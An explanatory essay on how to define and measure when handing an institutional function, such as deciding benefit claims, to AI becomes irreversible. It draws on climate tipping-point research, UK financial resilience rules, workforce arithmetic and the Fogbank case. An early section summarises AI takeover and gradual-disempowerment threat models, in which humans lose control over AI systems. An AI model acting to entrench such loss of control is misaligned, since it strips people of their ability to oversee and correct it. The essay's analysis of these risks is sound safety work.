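# When Handing a Function to AI Can No Longer Be Reversed: Competing Definitions and Their Measurement

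## What a point of no return means for a delegated function

A point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer undo a change or escape its outcome. The phrase is common in climate policy and in research on existential risk (threats to humanity's whole future), and writers on AI use it to describe the loss of human control over work that machines now do. A benefits office may let an AI system decide who receives a payment, or a hospital may let one read scans. At first the staff who did the work are still employed there, and the arrangement is easy to undo. Some years later most of them may have left, the caseload may have grown, and few people may know how to do the work. Researchers disagree about when such an arrangement becomes irreversible and how anyone would find out in time.

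A *function* is a continuing task that an institution must perform to a stated standard, such as deciding benefit claims. The standard matters because any institution could resume deciding claims if quality were ignored. *Delegation* means letting an AI system do the work of a function, regardless of who remains formally responsible. An official who signs a list of decisions that the AI produced has delegated the function, even if the law still names the official as the decision-maker. Job titles are therefore poor evidence of what an institution can still do. The number of *practitioners*, people who can currently perform the function unaided to the required standard, is better evidence.

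An institution may have to take a function back in two situations. In a *planned handback*, the AI keeps running until people are ready to replace it. In a *sudden loss*, the AI becomes unavailable or untrustworthy before they are ready, for example because the supplier goes bankrupt, a court forbids its use, or auditors discover months of wrong decisions. The same agency with the same staff might manage a planned handback but fail badly after a sudden loss. Slow training makes a planned handback more expensive for the agency, but after a sudden loss it leaves claimants without their income. Anyone who calls a function "past recovery" needs to specify which situation they mean.

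### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Toby Ord dates a disaster from the last time people could have done something about it, which he called the "time of action" in the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He had estimated a one-in-six chance that humanity would fail to get through the century with its potential intact, and he explained that this is how he decides when a disaster occurs. For an asteroid, the time of action is the last date on which a programme to deflect it or to stockpile food could still have worked, which may be years before it hits. This dating follows from Ord's definition of catastrophe. In another interview, the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), he describes humanity's potential in terms of the set of futures still open to it, and an existential catastrophe as the destruction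 of that potential, so the catastrophe can be complete before anybody has died.

Ord complicates his own asteroid example by noting that none of the deflection methods he came across would work on an asteroid large enough to threaten extinction, because a body ten times as wide has a thousand times the mass. Deflecting an asteroid of that size was never possible, so the time of action depends on food supplies alone. The time of action therefore depends on the available tools as well as on the asteroid, and inventing a stronger deflector would change it.

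Kokotajlo (2020), in the LessWrong post *The date of AI Takeover*, applied the same reasoning to AI. He argued that people who wanted to know when AI might take over the world, so they could plan their careers, needed an earlier date, the day on which those who work to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He gave three examples of how that day could come before any AI held political power. In one, a developer keeps a superhuman system confined, but nobody knows how to make it pursue the goals its makers intend, and rivals are about to build their own. In another, persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that no government will take the risk seriously. In the example closest to delegation, weak and narrow AI systems spread through the economy and earn a great deal of money, political opposition then blocks any attempt to slow them down or keep them out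 of positions of power, and people wish they had acted when that opposition was weaker.

Like Ord's, this definition depends on a particular group and what that group is able to do. It is also ambiguous, because near the end of the post Kokotajlo describes the point of no return both as the date when it is too late to change direction and as the date when risk reducers have significantly less influence than they used to. These dates can differ. A group might lose half its influence and still have enough to change direction, while a group that never had much could lose that ability after a small decline. Kokotajlo allows that influence may decline over several years and may already have started to. Critics take this idea much further and deny that any such point exists.

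*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is entirely about the slow version. It argues that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well partly because people control them deliberately, through voting and consumer choice, but more because these systems need people. A state that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a motive to educate them and keep their consent, and soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. If AI replaces people in these roles, the systems no longer need them, and people lose much of their control.

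The systems then act on one another. Companies that profit from AI can spend those profits on shaping law and public opinion, which brings more adoption and more profit. This can happen without any AI plotting it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could lead to an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence. They support the crucial step mostly by analogy with states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet seen a society that did not run on human labour. Their argument about the mechanism is serious, but it provides only weak evidence about timing.

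Several of the pressures Kulveit and colleagues describe would also affect a single institution. Firms that give up strict human oversight would probably outcompete firms that insist on it. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. People and employers also stop investing in a skill once they expect a machine to take it over, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. If they are right, the supply of practitioners can start to shrink before AI has done any of the work. They also describe politicians who still hold office but rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, to draft those laws, and even to tell them what the law currently is. This is delegation as defined above, because the politicians keep formal responsibility while the AI does the work.

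"Effectively irreversible" is hard to test, though. Kulveit and colleagues propose several metrics, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation. They admit that many of the systems they would like to measure lack outside reference points. Such metrics track how much people have handed over, not whether they could take it back. A firm that delegates 95% of its decisions but keeps a trained reserve might find it easier to take them back than one that delegates 40% and has nobody left who can make them. Measuring recoverability may be impossible for a whole civilisation, but it looks more manageable for one function in one institution, because the institution knows its caseload, staff and budget, or could find them out.

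### A general form for the definition

A delegated function has passed the point of no return when no action from a stated set, if begun now, would restore a stated level of service within a stated time and cost with a stated probability.

The same thing in symbols: let *A* be the set of actions, *s* the service level, *T* the time allowed, *C* the cost allowed and *p* the required probability. For any date *t*, let

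*R*(*t*) is the highest probability, over all actions in *A* begun at *t*, that people will be performing the function at level *s* by *t* + *T*, at a cost of at most *C*.

The function is past recovery at *t* if *R*(*t*) < *p*. The *crossing point* is the first date at which this holds.

The competing definitions of irreversibility specify these terms differently, and I suspect much of the disagreement comes from terms that nobody has stated.

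The set of actions is the term people most often leave vague. It might include rehiring retired staff at double pay, simplifying the rules so that each case takes less time, or passing emergency legislation. Buying another company's AI does not count, because it would restore the service without returning any of the function to people. An analyst can include every physically possible action or only those a government would agree to. Under the narrower definition, a function could be past recovery simply because people no longer want to switch the AI off.

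The time allowed matters just as much. A function that no one could restore in a month may be recoverable over ten years, so a point of no return always depends on a time limit, *T*. A planned handback allows a long *T* because the AI covers the work in the meantime, while a sudden loss of the AI allows only a short one. The required probability, *p*, also affects the date. An institution that wants 95% confidence of recovery reaches its crossing point no later than one that accepts even odds, and usually earlier. A crossing need not be permanent, since a better training method or a simpler law could lift *R*(*t*) above *p* again.

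An institution can pass the crossing point without any visible change, and the AI may go on deciding claims as it did the day before. The institution therefore also needs a *warning threshold*, a measured value that it reaches while there is still time to notice it, agree on a response and carry that out to prevent the crossing. Some measures could define a crossing point well but be useless as warnings, for example if the only way to take the measurement were to switch the AI off and see whether people coped.

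### The climate precedent

Climate researchers have already calculated a point of no return defined this way. In *The point of no return for climate action*, Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018) worked out how late governments could begin to cut emissions and still keep warming in 2100 below a chosen target with a chosen probability.

They first fitted a fairly simple model to the output of a large family of climate models and added random variation, so that each run produced one possible future. They then held the policy fixed and varied the year it started, with emissions growing by 1% a year until then. Their moderate policy raises the share of renewable energy by two percentage points a year from its 2015 level of 14%, and their fast policy raises it by five. Their extreme policy ends fossil emissions at once, which is the physical limit of what anyone could do. For each starting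 year, they counted the share of runs that ended below the target in 2100. The point of no return is the earliest starting year for which this share is too small. If governments waited until 2040 to begin the moderate policy, they would have a 47% chance of meeting a 2°C target and a 2% chance of meeting a 1.5°C target.

For the 2°C target, with no removal of carbon dioxide from the air, Aengenheyster and colleagues arrived at these dates:

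| Policy | 50% chance of success | 67% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 2040 | 2035 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Fast | 2050 | 2045 | 2036 | 2032 |
| Extreme | 2056 | 2051 | 2042 | 2038 |

Every cell uses the same climate model, but the dates range over 34 years because the policy and the tolerance for risk differ. At 67%, replacing the moderate policy with the extreme one moves the date 16 years later. Keeping the moderate policy but requiring 95% moves it 13 years earlier. A 10% change in the most influential physical parameter moved the date by four to eight years in the cases that Aengenheyster and colleagues tested. The terms map closely onto the general form, with the policy as the set of actions, the temperature target as the service level, and 2100 as the deadline. Cost enters only indirectly, through the pace of change that someone considers feasible.

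Later developments show that whether a climate target is past its point of no return can depend on its exact wording. According to JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026), no assessed pathway now keeps warming to 1.5°C without temporarily exceeding it. The lowest peak is around 1.7°C, at even odds, and the pathways that return to 1.5°C by 2100 rely on removing substantial amounts of carbon dioxide. On those assessments, a target of never exceeding 1.5°C is past its point of no return, but a target of being below 1.5°C in 2100, the form Aengenheyster and colleagues used, is still reachable if carbon removal counts as an available action. The UN Environment Programme report covered by the news site Common Dreams likewise accepts that the overshoot is coming but rejects the label "point of no return" for it.

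The model does not carry over so easily. Aengenheyster and colleagues could date a crossing because they ran many simulated futures. The real climate runs only once, and they expect that people will probably recognise the crossing of a temperature threshold only in hindsight, which they see as a reason for more caution beforehand. An institution that has delegated a function is in a worse position, since it will rarely have a tested model of how its skills decay and return. It has to rely on rougher evidence, such as staff counts, training times and the experience of organisations that tried to restart something they had stopped.

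### An invented benefits agency

Suppose that a benefits agency has handed the deciding of claims to AI. The agency is invented and its figures are deliberately round:

- Before the delegation, it decided 1 million claims a year at two hours each, with 1,250 assessors who each worked 1,600 hours a year.
- AI now decides 3 million claims a year.
- 400 people can still do the work, and 10% of them leave each year.
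- Training a new assessor takes 18 months.
- Urgent claims make up 10% of demand and can wait eight weeks.

The list contains no budget, no required probability and no set of permitted actions. It also leaves open whether people would have to decide all 3 million claims, the 1 million they used to decide, or only the urgent ones. A minister planning to return the work to people over several years would make these choices differently from a manager whose system failed this morning, though both would start with the same 400 people.

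## When recovery would take longer than people can wait

For the manager whose system failed this morning, the deadline comes from the claimants, who can go without a decision for only so long. One definition of irreversibility makes that deadline the test. *Reconstitution time* is the time from the decision to reclaim a function until people perform it at a stated service level. The *maximum tolerable period of disruption* is the longest interruption before the harm becomes unacceptable. A function is lost when

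*D* > *M*

where *D* is the reconstitution time and *M* is the maximum tolerable period. In the general form above, this sets the time allowed, *T*, equal to *M*. The service level, *s*, becomes the *minimum service level*, the reduced output that is still acceptable during an interruption.

The argument for this definition is that a long delay can do lasting harm to the people who depend on the function. A definition that required permanent loss of the function would hardly ever apply, but a family evicted while the agency retrains its staff does not get its home back when the training ends. This definition also uses quantities that many organisations already estimate, because the limit and the methods for setting it come from business continuity, the practice of keeping services going through fires, strikes and computer failures. Continuity planners do not normally use them to decide whether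 a change is irreversible, and this change of purpose causes some of the difficulties below.

### How organisations set the limit

The main international standard, ISO's *Security and resilience* (ISO 22301, 2019), defines business continuity as an organisation's capability to keep delivering products and services within acceptable time frames and at a predefined capacity during a disruption. A time limit therefore needs to be paired with a service level.

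The Art of Service's *ISO 22301:2019 8.2.2* sets out the order of the analysis. An organisation first decides which kinds of harm matter and how to judge them. It then identifies the activities behind its services and estimates how the harm from interrupting each one grows over time. The maximum tolerable period for an activity ends when failing to resume it would become unacceptable. Within that period, the organisation sets shorter target times for resuming at a minimum capacity, and works out which resources and suppliers it would need. The standard calls that capacity the "minimum business continuity objective", which the glossary in the University of Oxford's *Business Continuity* pages defines by what is acceptable to the organisation, and this may differ from what its customers would accept.

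The target time, called the recovery time objective, must be shorter than the time until the harm becomes unacceptable, according to the 2012 edition of the standard as quoted in BCMpedia's *Recovery Time Objective (RTO)*. In an example from PECB's *Key definitions used in ISO 22301 and ISO 22313*, a bank gives itself six hours to restore its online payment system. The criterion uses reconstitution time instead of this target because a benefits agency could write "eight weeks" in its plan while needing 18 months to train an assessor.

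Some continuity figures also depend on having staff who can do the work by hand. PECB suggests that a hospital could accept losing up to 24 hours of billing data because staff can re-enter it manually. If AI later takes over billing and the clerks leave, the 24-hour figure no longer holds, even though nobody has edited the plan. ISOQAR's *Guide to the requirements of BS EN ISO 22301:2019* (2025) recommends reviewing continuity arrangements after any significant change in personnel, processes or technology, and delegating a function to AI usually changes all three.

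### Impact tolerances in UK finance

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) requires UK banks and insurers to set limits of this kind, called *impact tolerances*, for every important business service. These are services to outside users that, if disrupted, could threaten the firm, its insurance policyholders or the UK's financial stability. An impact tolerance is the maximum tolerable level of disruption, which firms must state as a length of time, though they can add other measures. For example, a bank might decide that payments must not run below a certain percentage of normal capacity for more than a certain number of hours.

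In its supervisory statement SS1/21, the PRA describes one way to find the limit. The firm imagines longer and longer outages of the service until the damage would no longer be tolerable. If five days without the service would put financial stability at risk, the firm must set its tolerance at less than five days. It ignores the cause and probability of the outage, and the tolerance must hold at peak times as well as on quiet days. The method suits AI fairly well because few firms could give a credible probability that their AI will fail next year.

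The result depends on whose harm counts. The PRA gives the example of a firm that keeps securities safe for asset managers. Its customers may suffer harm after six hours of disruption, while the threat to the firm's own soundness begins after eight, so the same service has two tolerances. An institution also sets its own tolerance, subject to its board and supervisors, so it could make a function count as reversible simply by deciding that people can wait longer. It would be better to make the wait less harmful. For example, a benefits agency could pay urgent claimants a provisional amount until somebody decides their claims.

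Since the end of March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios, even when a supplier does the work. They test this on paper, in simulations or on live systems. They can make a scenario harsher by removing more resources, such as staff, technology or premises, or by keeping a resource unavailable for longer. The PRA wants some tests to cover scenarios in which the firm expects to fail, because supervisors and managers learn from those too.

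A firm could use this method to test whether its current staff would cope without AI for six months. But firms choose their own scenarios, so a firm could pass its tests for years without trying that one. The PRA also accepts that rapid technological change may leave a firm temporarily unable to stay within its tolerance, since improving resilience is slow. Firms that replace staff with AI could plausibly claim that allowance.

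### What an exit plan has to show

Firms that buy AI from a supplier also have to plan how they would leave that supplier. An off-the-shelf machine learning model may not count as outsourcing. But under *SS2/21*, the PRA's statement on outsourcing and other third-party arrangements, a firm that depends heavily on such a model needs controls as robust as those for equally important outsourcing.

For important outsourcing, the PRA expects a documented exit plan that treats two situations separately. A "stressed exit" follows an event such as the supplier's insolvency, while a planned exit happens for commercial, performance or strategic reasons. This is nearly the distinction between sudden loss and planned handback. The PRA concentrates on stressed exits.

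The firm should start planning before it signs the contract. It should estimate what leaving would cost, how long it would take and what resources it would need, and choose indicators that would trigger an exit. It should also identify the necessary skills, define success in measurable terms and test the plan as far as it can. Taking the work back in-house is one option. In 2019 the PRA reviewed insurers' plans for the failure of companies that administered their policies. Among the good practices it found was that an insurer intending to take the work back should consider whether it would need more staff, where they would be based, whether it had the infrastructure, and how long the change would take. An insurer that had answered those questions properly would know its reconstitution time.

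Another item on the PRA's list, a contract term that lets an insurer take over the supplier's employees, is poorly suited to AI. It works when the people who know how to administer the policies still exist and work for the supplier, but an AI supplier may employ nobody who has ever administered a policy.

The EU has similar rules in Article 28 of its Digital Operational Resilience Act, available on EUR-Lex. Financial firms need exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions, and these must cover declining quality as well as a supplier's failure. Firms must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting their business, breaching regulatory requirements or harming client service. They also need tested plans for moving the service to another provider or taking it back in-house.

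That "or" limits how much an exit plan can prove. The PRA has no preferred form of exit either, because it is concerned with whether the service continues. A firm can satisfy both regulators by arranging a second AI supplier, even if none of its own staff could do the work. This is quite reasonable for a supervisor who wants payments to go through, but it means that an approved exit plan may be no evidence that people could take the function back. A firm that built its own AI has no supplier to leave, so it may have no exit plan, though its impact tolerances still apply.

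### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, applied these rules to AI directly. Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, argues that firms mostly check whether an AI system is accurate, fair and well documented, and much less often whether the service would survive without it. The proposed remedy is to classify each use of AI by how critical it is to the service and by what could replace it. There are three classes of replacement, which say different things about people:

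| Class | What replaces the AI | Could people take over? |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutable | Another model or supplier, with acceptable effort and time | Unknown, since the replacement is also AI |
| Degradable | A reduced or non-AI process, within the impact tolerance | Yes, if the process is manual and the staff are ready |
| Irreducible | Nothing viable | No, or not in time |

When the only alternative to the AI is human work, the time criterion separates degradable dependencies from irreducible ones. When there are other alternatives, this classification and the time criterion can give different results. For example, a firm with three interchangeable AI suppliers and no human practitioners has a substitutable dependency, but it has lost the function by the time criterion.

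Two of Shelby's examples show how a dependency moves from one class to another. In one, a bank uses an AI assistant to answer customers' questions but keeps a contact centre large enough to take all the calls, so the dependency is degradable. If the assistant works well, however, managers will be tempted to shrink the contact centre, and below some size it can no longer absorb the calls. In the other, a firm replaces a rule-based system for monitoring transactions with a machine learning model and then decommissions the old system. The dependency becomes irreducible that day, unless the firm pays to maintain a set of fallback rules.

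Firms often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. Shelby accepts it only if the human process has staff who can still work without the AI and who practise often enough to keep that ability. Shelby calls a fallback that does not meet these conditions "fictional" and treats the dependency as irreducible, even if the firm's register says otherwise. Shelby explains how a firm could be wrong about its own position, but uses stylised examples and does not count how many real fallbacks are fictional.

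Competence is probably harder to check than staffing, because someone who used to do the work may look ready to do it again. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) theorize that such a person needs both attention and skill to take over. Attention here means being in the habit of deciding instead of accepting what the system proposes, and people can recover it within minutes or hours. The underlying skill fades over weeks to years and comes back only with practice. A procedure that gives people a pause and a manual-control button can therefore restore their attention without restoring their skill.

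People relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it, as psychologists have known since the nineteenth century. Margondai and colleagues accept this, but their "re-entry barrier" concerns timing: "recovery requires time that the moment of re-entry does not grant". A pilot who needs a month of practice to regain a skill is of little use in a ten-minute emergency. Benefits decisions are less urgent, so the barrier may be low for a returning assessor. New recruits never had the skill, so they need the full training.

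Margondai and colleagues also predict that unaided performance holds up fairly well as people delegate more, then drops sharply. If so, an institution's reconstitution time could jump after years of reassuring results. They have not tested this, and they say that a steady, linear decline would refute it. They add that the drop would come at different points for different people, so a group's average could fall smoothly even if every member's performance dropped sharply. An agency that tracked only the average score of its 400 practitioners could miss these individual drops.

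To keep the barrier low, Margondai and colleagues suggest measures such as regular periods of unaided work and software that makes clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Earlier experiments found that designs like the latter reduce reliance on wrong AI advice, but take more effort to use and are less popular. Margondai and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that any such measure prevents skills from fading in the long run.

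### When the AI keeps running but is wrong

The tolerances discussed so far measure time from when the service stops. Shelby's main criticism of existing tolerances is that AI often fails without stopping. Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications and then begins to attract a new kind of customer. The model still scores every application on time and in the usual format, but its scores fit the new customers less and less well. Monitoring that checks only whether the system responds will show no fault, and if the bank defines its tolerance only as hours of outage, it will never record this failure as a breach.

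This is a fair criticism of tolerances based only on duration, but the PRA's rules cover more than duration. Under SS1/21, a service that continues with "insufficient integrity" is not within its tolerance, and firms should test for this as well as for outages. SS1/21 also recognises that continuing a service may do more harm than suspending it, for instance when a firm cannot vouch for its data. However, the PRA does not set a numerical threshold for insufficient integrity. Shelby wants firms to decide in advance how inaccurate a model can become before they treat it as failed, and to watch for that point by monitoring changes in the incoming cases and testing the model on cases with known answers.

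A claims system needs practitioners who know those answers, so an institution that loses them also loses some of its ability to notice that it needs them. Another obstacle, Shelby points out, is that firms find it much harder to watch a model closely when they reach it through a supplier's interface, where the supplier may change the version without notice, than when they run it themselves.

Undetected errors also use up the time for recovery. If a fault goes unnoticed for a period *L*, people have already suffered the disruption for that long when the institution finds out. The test becomes

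*D* > *M* − *L*

If urgent claimants can wait eight weeks and the AI has been wrongly refusing them for six months, the right-hand side is negative. The agency exceeded the limit for the earliest claimants before anyone could act, and even an instant takeover would protect only later ones. A firm applying the time criterion to AI therefore needs an estimate of how long errors can go unnoticed, which the usual continuity figures do not include.

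### The agency after a sudden loss

The invented agency receives 3 million claims a year, of which 10%, or 300,000, are urgent. At two hours a claim, its 400 practitioners can decide 320,000 a year, or about 10.7% of the total. If the AI fails and all 400 move to urgent claims at once, they can decide every urgent claim but cannot provide the full service. The first new assessors will not be ready for 18 months, and by then roughly 4 million other claims would be waiting.

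Whether the agency has lost the function depends on the minimum service level. If the level is "urgent claims within eight weeks", reconstitution takes as long as reassigning the staff. If it is "all claims", *D* is at least 18 months, and the function is lost unless ordinary claimants can wait that long. Somebody would have to set a limit on their wait before the criterion could be applied.

Even the urgent service needs 375 practitioners, which leaves a margin of only 25. With 10% leaving each year, the number falls below 375 after a little over seven months, and urgent claims begin to pile up. A queue can form without immediately breaking the eight-week limit. After 18 months it would hold about 12,000 urgent claims, a little more than two weeks' work, and without any new assessors the wait would reach eight weeks after about 26 months. The agency could therefore delay training by roughly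 eight months and still meet the limit for urgent claims.

That result assumes that the urgent claims arrive already sorted. If the AI previously did the sorting, someone else now has to. If practitioners spend one minute on each of the 3 million claims, sorting takes 50,000 hours a year, and the agency has only 40,000 to spare. The queue then starts growing on the first day, and the wait passes eight weeks after about 17 months, just before the first recruits finish, which changes the verdict. Adding a tick-box for urgent need to the claim form, or having clerks do the sorting, would restore the original verdict.

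Hidden errors would be worse than an outage. Rechecking every urgent decision from a single month would take the practitioners another 50,000 hours. They could do this in their spare time over 15 months if nobody left, but people do leave, so the rechecking would take time away from new urgent claims. An agency that had missed the errors for half a year would have to choose between helping the people it had already wronged and processing new applications.

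### Whether a planned handback escapes the test

All of this assumes that the AI is gone. Suppose instead that it works well, but ministers decide on principle that people should judge claims again within ten years. The AI covers the work in the meantime, so there is no disruption and the maximum tolerable period never starts. A long reconstitution time then delays the change but does not prevent it. Similarly, Article 30 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires contracts for critical or important functions to include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the firm moves to another supplier or an in-house solution.

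I think this objection succeeds against the simple version of the criterion. Under that version, a function is lost whenever training takes longer than users can wait and the reserve of practitioners is too small, even if the institution could take the work back slowly. Many skilled jobs take years to learn, and few services can stop for years, so many functions would be classed as lost even though an institution could recover them with enough time.

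Defenders of the criterion can answer that institutions usually reclaim a function from an AI because something has gone wrong, such as systematic errors, a security breach or a court ruling against the system. In those cases they cannot leave the AI running for another ten years. The transition period in the EU rules obliges the supplier to keep the service going but does not improve the AI's decisions. The PRA suggests contracts or escrow (leaving the software with a third party for safekeeping) so that a firm can continue using a system after its supplier fails. That helps if the supplier is bankrupt and the model is sound, but not if the model itself is the problem.

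Both sides are describing the same missing quantity, the time for which the AI can acceptably keep running after the decision to take the function back. Call it *K*. For a failure that people notice at once, the function is lost when

*D* > *K* + *M*

If the loss is complete and sudden, *K* is zero and the original criterion applies again. In the ministers' ten-year plan, *K* is ten years and the function is probably recoverable. Most real cases probably fall in between, because an institution that distrusts its AI can often restrict it to simple cases or have people check its decisions. But checking takes practitioners' time, and the agency has almost none left.

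A second AI system could also fill the gap. If the agency can switch to another supplier's model within weeks, people can take the function back on a planned schedule instead of suddenly, which makes Shelby's substitutable class valuable for recovery by people after all. The alternatives would remain usable after an error in one company's software, but not after a court ruling against automated decisions. Shelby also warns that many services rely on the same few underlying models, so two suppliers' products may share a fault.

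An institution might also keep running an AI that it no longer trusts. Suppose the agency learns that its system wrongly decides one claim in twenty. If it switches the system off, nearly nine claims in ten get no decision. A minister could defend leaving it on, and the PRA similarly does not want a tolerance to force firms into inappropriate actions during a disruption. *K* is then long, and the function is still recoverable by the formula. But the agency is keeping a system that it would stop if it had more practitioners, and that loss of choice is much of what people fear when they talk about a point of no return. The formula accounts for that loss only if the institution fixes *K* before the failure, by deciding how many wrong decisions it would accept and for how long.

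The AI could also fail during a planned handback. If it failed in the third year of a ten-year programme, the agency would have to manage with the staff it had by then. Training enough people to handle urgent claims first would protect the claimants most harmed by waiting, even if it delayed the full handback.

The 18-month figure depends on the agency being able to train as many people at once as it needs. After a sudden loss, the same 400 people would have to teach the trainees and decide the urgent claims.

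## When too few people remain to do or teach the work

That double duty is the basis of another definition of irreversibility, which counts people instead of time. An institution has lost a function when

*N* < *S* + *E*

where *N* is the number of practitioners, *S* is the number who must work to provide the minimum service, and *E* is the number who must teach to replace those who leave. Below this level the institution can keep up the service for now or train enough successors, but it cannot do both. If it puts the service first, its practitioners leave over the years and nobody takes their place. If it puts teaching first, some people who depend on the service go without.

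For the invented agency, *S* is 375, the number of practitioners who can decide every urgent claim. Suppose each teacher works full-time with three trainees. A workforce of 395 loses about 40 people a year, so with 18 months of training it needs about 60 trainees at a time, and therefore 20 teachers. Adding the 20 teachers to the 375 practitioners gives a threshold of 395. The agency has 400 people, so without recruits it would fall below the threshold in about six weeks. The earlier estimate that it could put off training for eight months left out the teachers' time and relied on claimants waiting in a queue.

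The threshold should therefore be higher than zero practitioners. An institution runs out of teachers long before it runs out of practitioners, because a teacher needs time away from the work and often more experience than the work requires. Managers under pressure also tend to move teachers back to deciding claims, since delayed decisions do harm this month and the harm from not training a successor takes 18 months to appear.

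A total headcount can hide a shortage in one role. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give the example of ICLR, a large machine learning conference, where submissions rose by about 60% between 2024 and 2025. The conference more than doubled its reviewer list, partly through a new rule on reciprocal reviewing. The rule did not cover area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help reach decisions. Their number grew by only 32%, so submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1.

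### Age and intake

Two agencies with the same headcount can have very different prospects if their practitioners differ in age. Suppose that each has 400 practitioners and loses 40 in the first year. In one, people of all ages leave at a steady 10% a year, and about 140 remain after ten years. In the other, everyone is within ten years of retirement and 40 retire every year, so nobody remains after ten years. The headcounts are still similar after five years, at 236 and 200, but data on the practitioners' ages would have shown the difference at the start.

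Trainee intake matters even more, because 40 new practitioners a year would hold either agency at 400. An agency can also cut intake without anyone noticing a loss, because every experienced assessor is still at work when the training scheme closes. The anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could begin this way. AI may also take over the simple cases that beginners used to learn from, making the remaining trainees harder to teach. Simulated cases could replace some of that practice, though Gan and Gan point out that someone has to check, task by task, whether they cover the range of cases that real work would have provided.

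Counting practitioners correctly also requires evidence that they still practise. US rules for nuclear reactor operators, which Gan and Gan describe, are a good model. To stay active, a licensed operator must do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming, and every operator takes an annual test. A benefits agency that applied a similar rule might find that many of its 400 practitioners were former assessors who now only approve the AI's decisions.

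### Knowledge that people cannot write down

The people criterion assumes that a new generation could not learn the work just from the manuals left behind. The best-known argument for this assumption comes from research on nuclear weapons that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi published in 1995. Their summary for newspaper readers, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, challenges the common belief that nobody can "uninvent" the bomb. Textbook physics will survive, they argue, but building a weapon also takes *tacit knowledge*, which people cannot put fully into words, like the knowledge of how to ride a bicycle. If everyone who holds this knowledge died before passing it on, others could recreate it only through a process much like the original invention.

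The Manhattan Project shows how much work remained after the physics had been written down. In 1942 its future scientific director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. Less than three years later, the Los Alamos laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the book version of the argument. Much of the extra work was engineering, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

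By the late 1980s weapons designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they still relied on judgement. One had tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design and had given up. A newcomer with a suitable background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained, mostly by working beside senior designers. The United States then had about fifty good designers, and had never had more than about eighty. Losing a few dozen people would therefore damage a skill like this more than losing any document.

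MacKenzie also describes a case in which people had the documents but not the teachers. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb, but copying it took four years, slightly longer than developing the original. The head of the Soviet design team asked for 70 people but needed many times that number.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The Soviet Union had to build a whole atomic industry in a country wrecked by war, so the four years cover much more than relearning tacit skills. The American designers were opposing a ban on nuclear tests at the time, and MacKenzie acknowledges that they had reasons to stress how much depended on their judgement. He also reports that the first test in every other country's programme seems to have succeeded, which counts against the strongest form of the argument. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept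 that people willing to take short cuts could assemble a crude device reasonably quickly.

People who lose their teachers can often recover a skill, but they have to repeat much of the original learning, and the result may differ from what their predecessors made. How far this applies to other work depends on how much that work relies on tacit knowledge. Deciding benefit claims probably involves less of it than designing warheads, because much of the job is applying written rules, while medical diagnosis may be closer to warhead design. Later work on disarmament treats the loss of practitioners as only part of what makes a change permanent. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) places the erosion of tacit knowledge alongside the dismantling of materials and institutions, and changes in how people think about the weapons.

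### The test case of Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried on US submarines. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American stockpile, decided to extend the warhead's life and needed more Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the agency had kept few records of how workers made the material in the 1980s. By 2000, almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained of the old production facilities.

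NNSA recognised the danger and made a sensible plan. It would open a new plant by March 2005, which left two years to relearn the process, and practise at the pilot plant in the meantime. It would also develop a substitute material. But NNSA carried out little of the plan. The new plant opened about a year late. Work at the pilot plant stopped for lack of money after 2003 and resumed only in part. NNSA shelved the substitute, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again, having done so before. Yet it had warned in its own review of an earlier warhead programme that this assumption is often wrong.

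In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million for the substitute, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians ready.

In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied having lost the knowledge but admitted that the departure of experienced staff had made rebuilding harder. It also said that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. The Center argued that poor planning contributed at least as much to the trouble as a shortage of trained staff. GAO's dates give this some support, since the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matches the delay to the warhead. But planning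 cannot be the whole explanation, because with experienced staff and good records, NNSA would have had much less to relearn, and the plant's late opening would have mattered less.

*Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, from The War Zone, summarises a Los Alamos journal article containing the strongest evidence for tacit knowledge. Staff reconstructed the process from historical records, and their Fogbank was purer than the original. The warhead needed the missing impurity, so they had to change the process to put it back. This fits MacKenzie's point that copies made without the original makers tend to differ. Even the original makers might not have been able to explain why the impurity mattered, but it would have stayed in if they had kept working as before.

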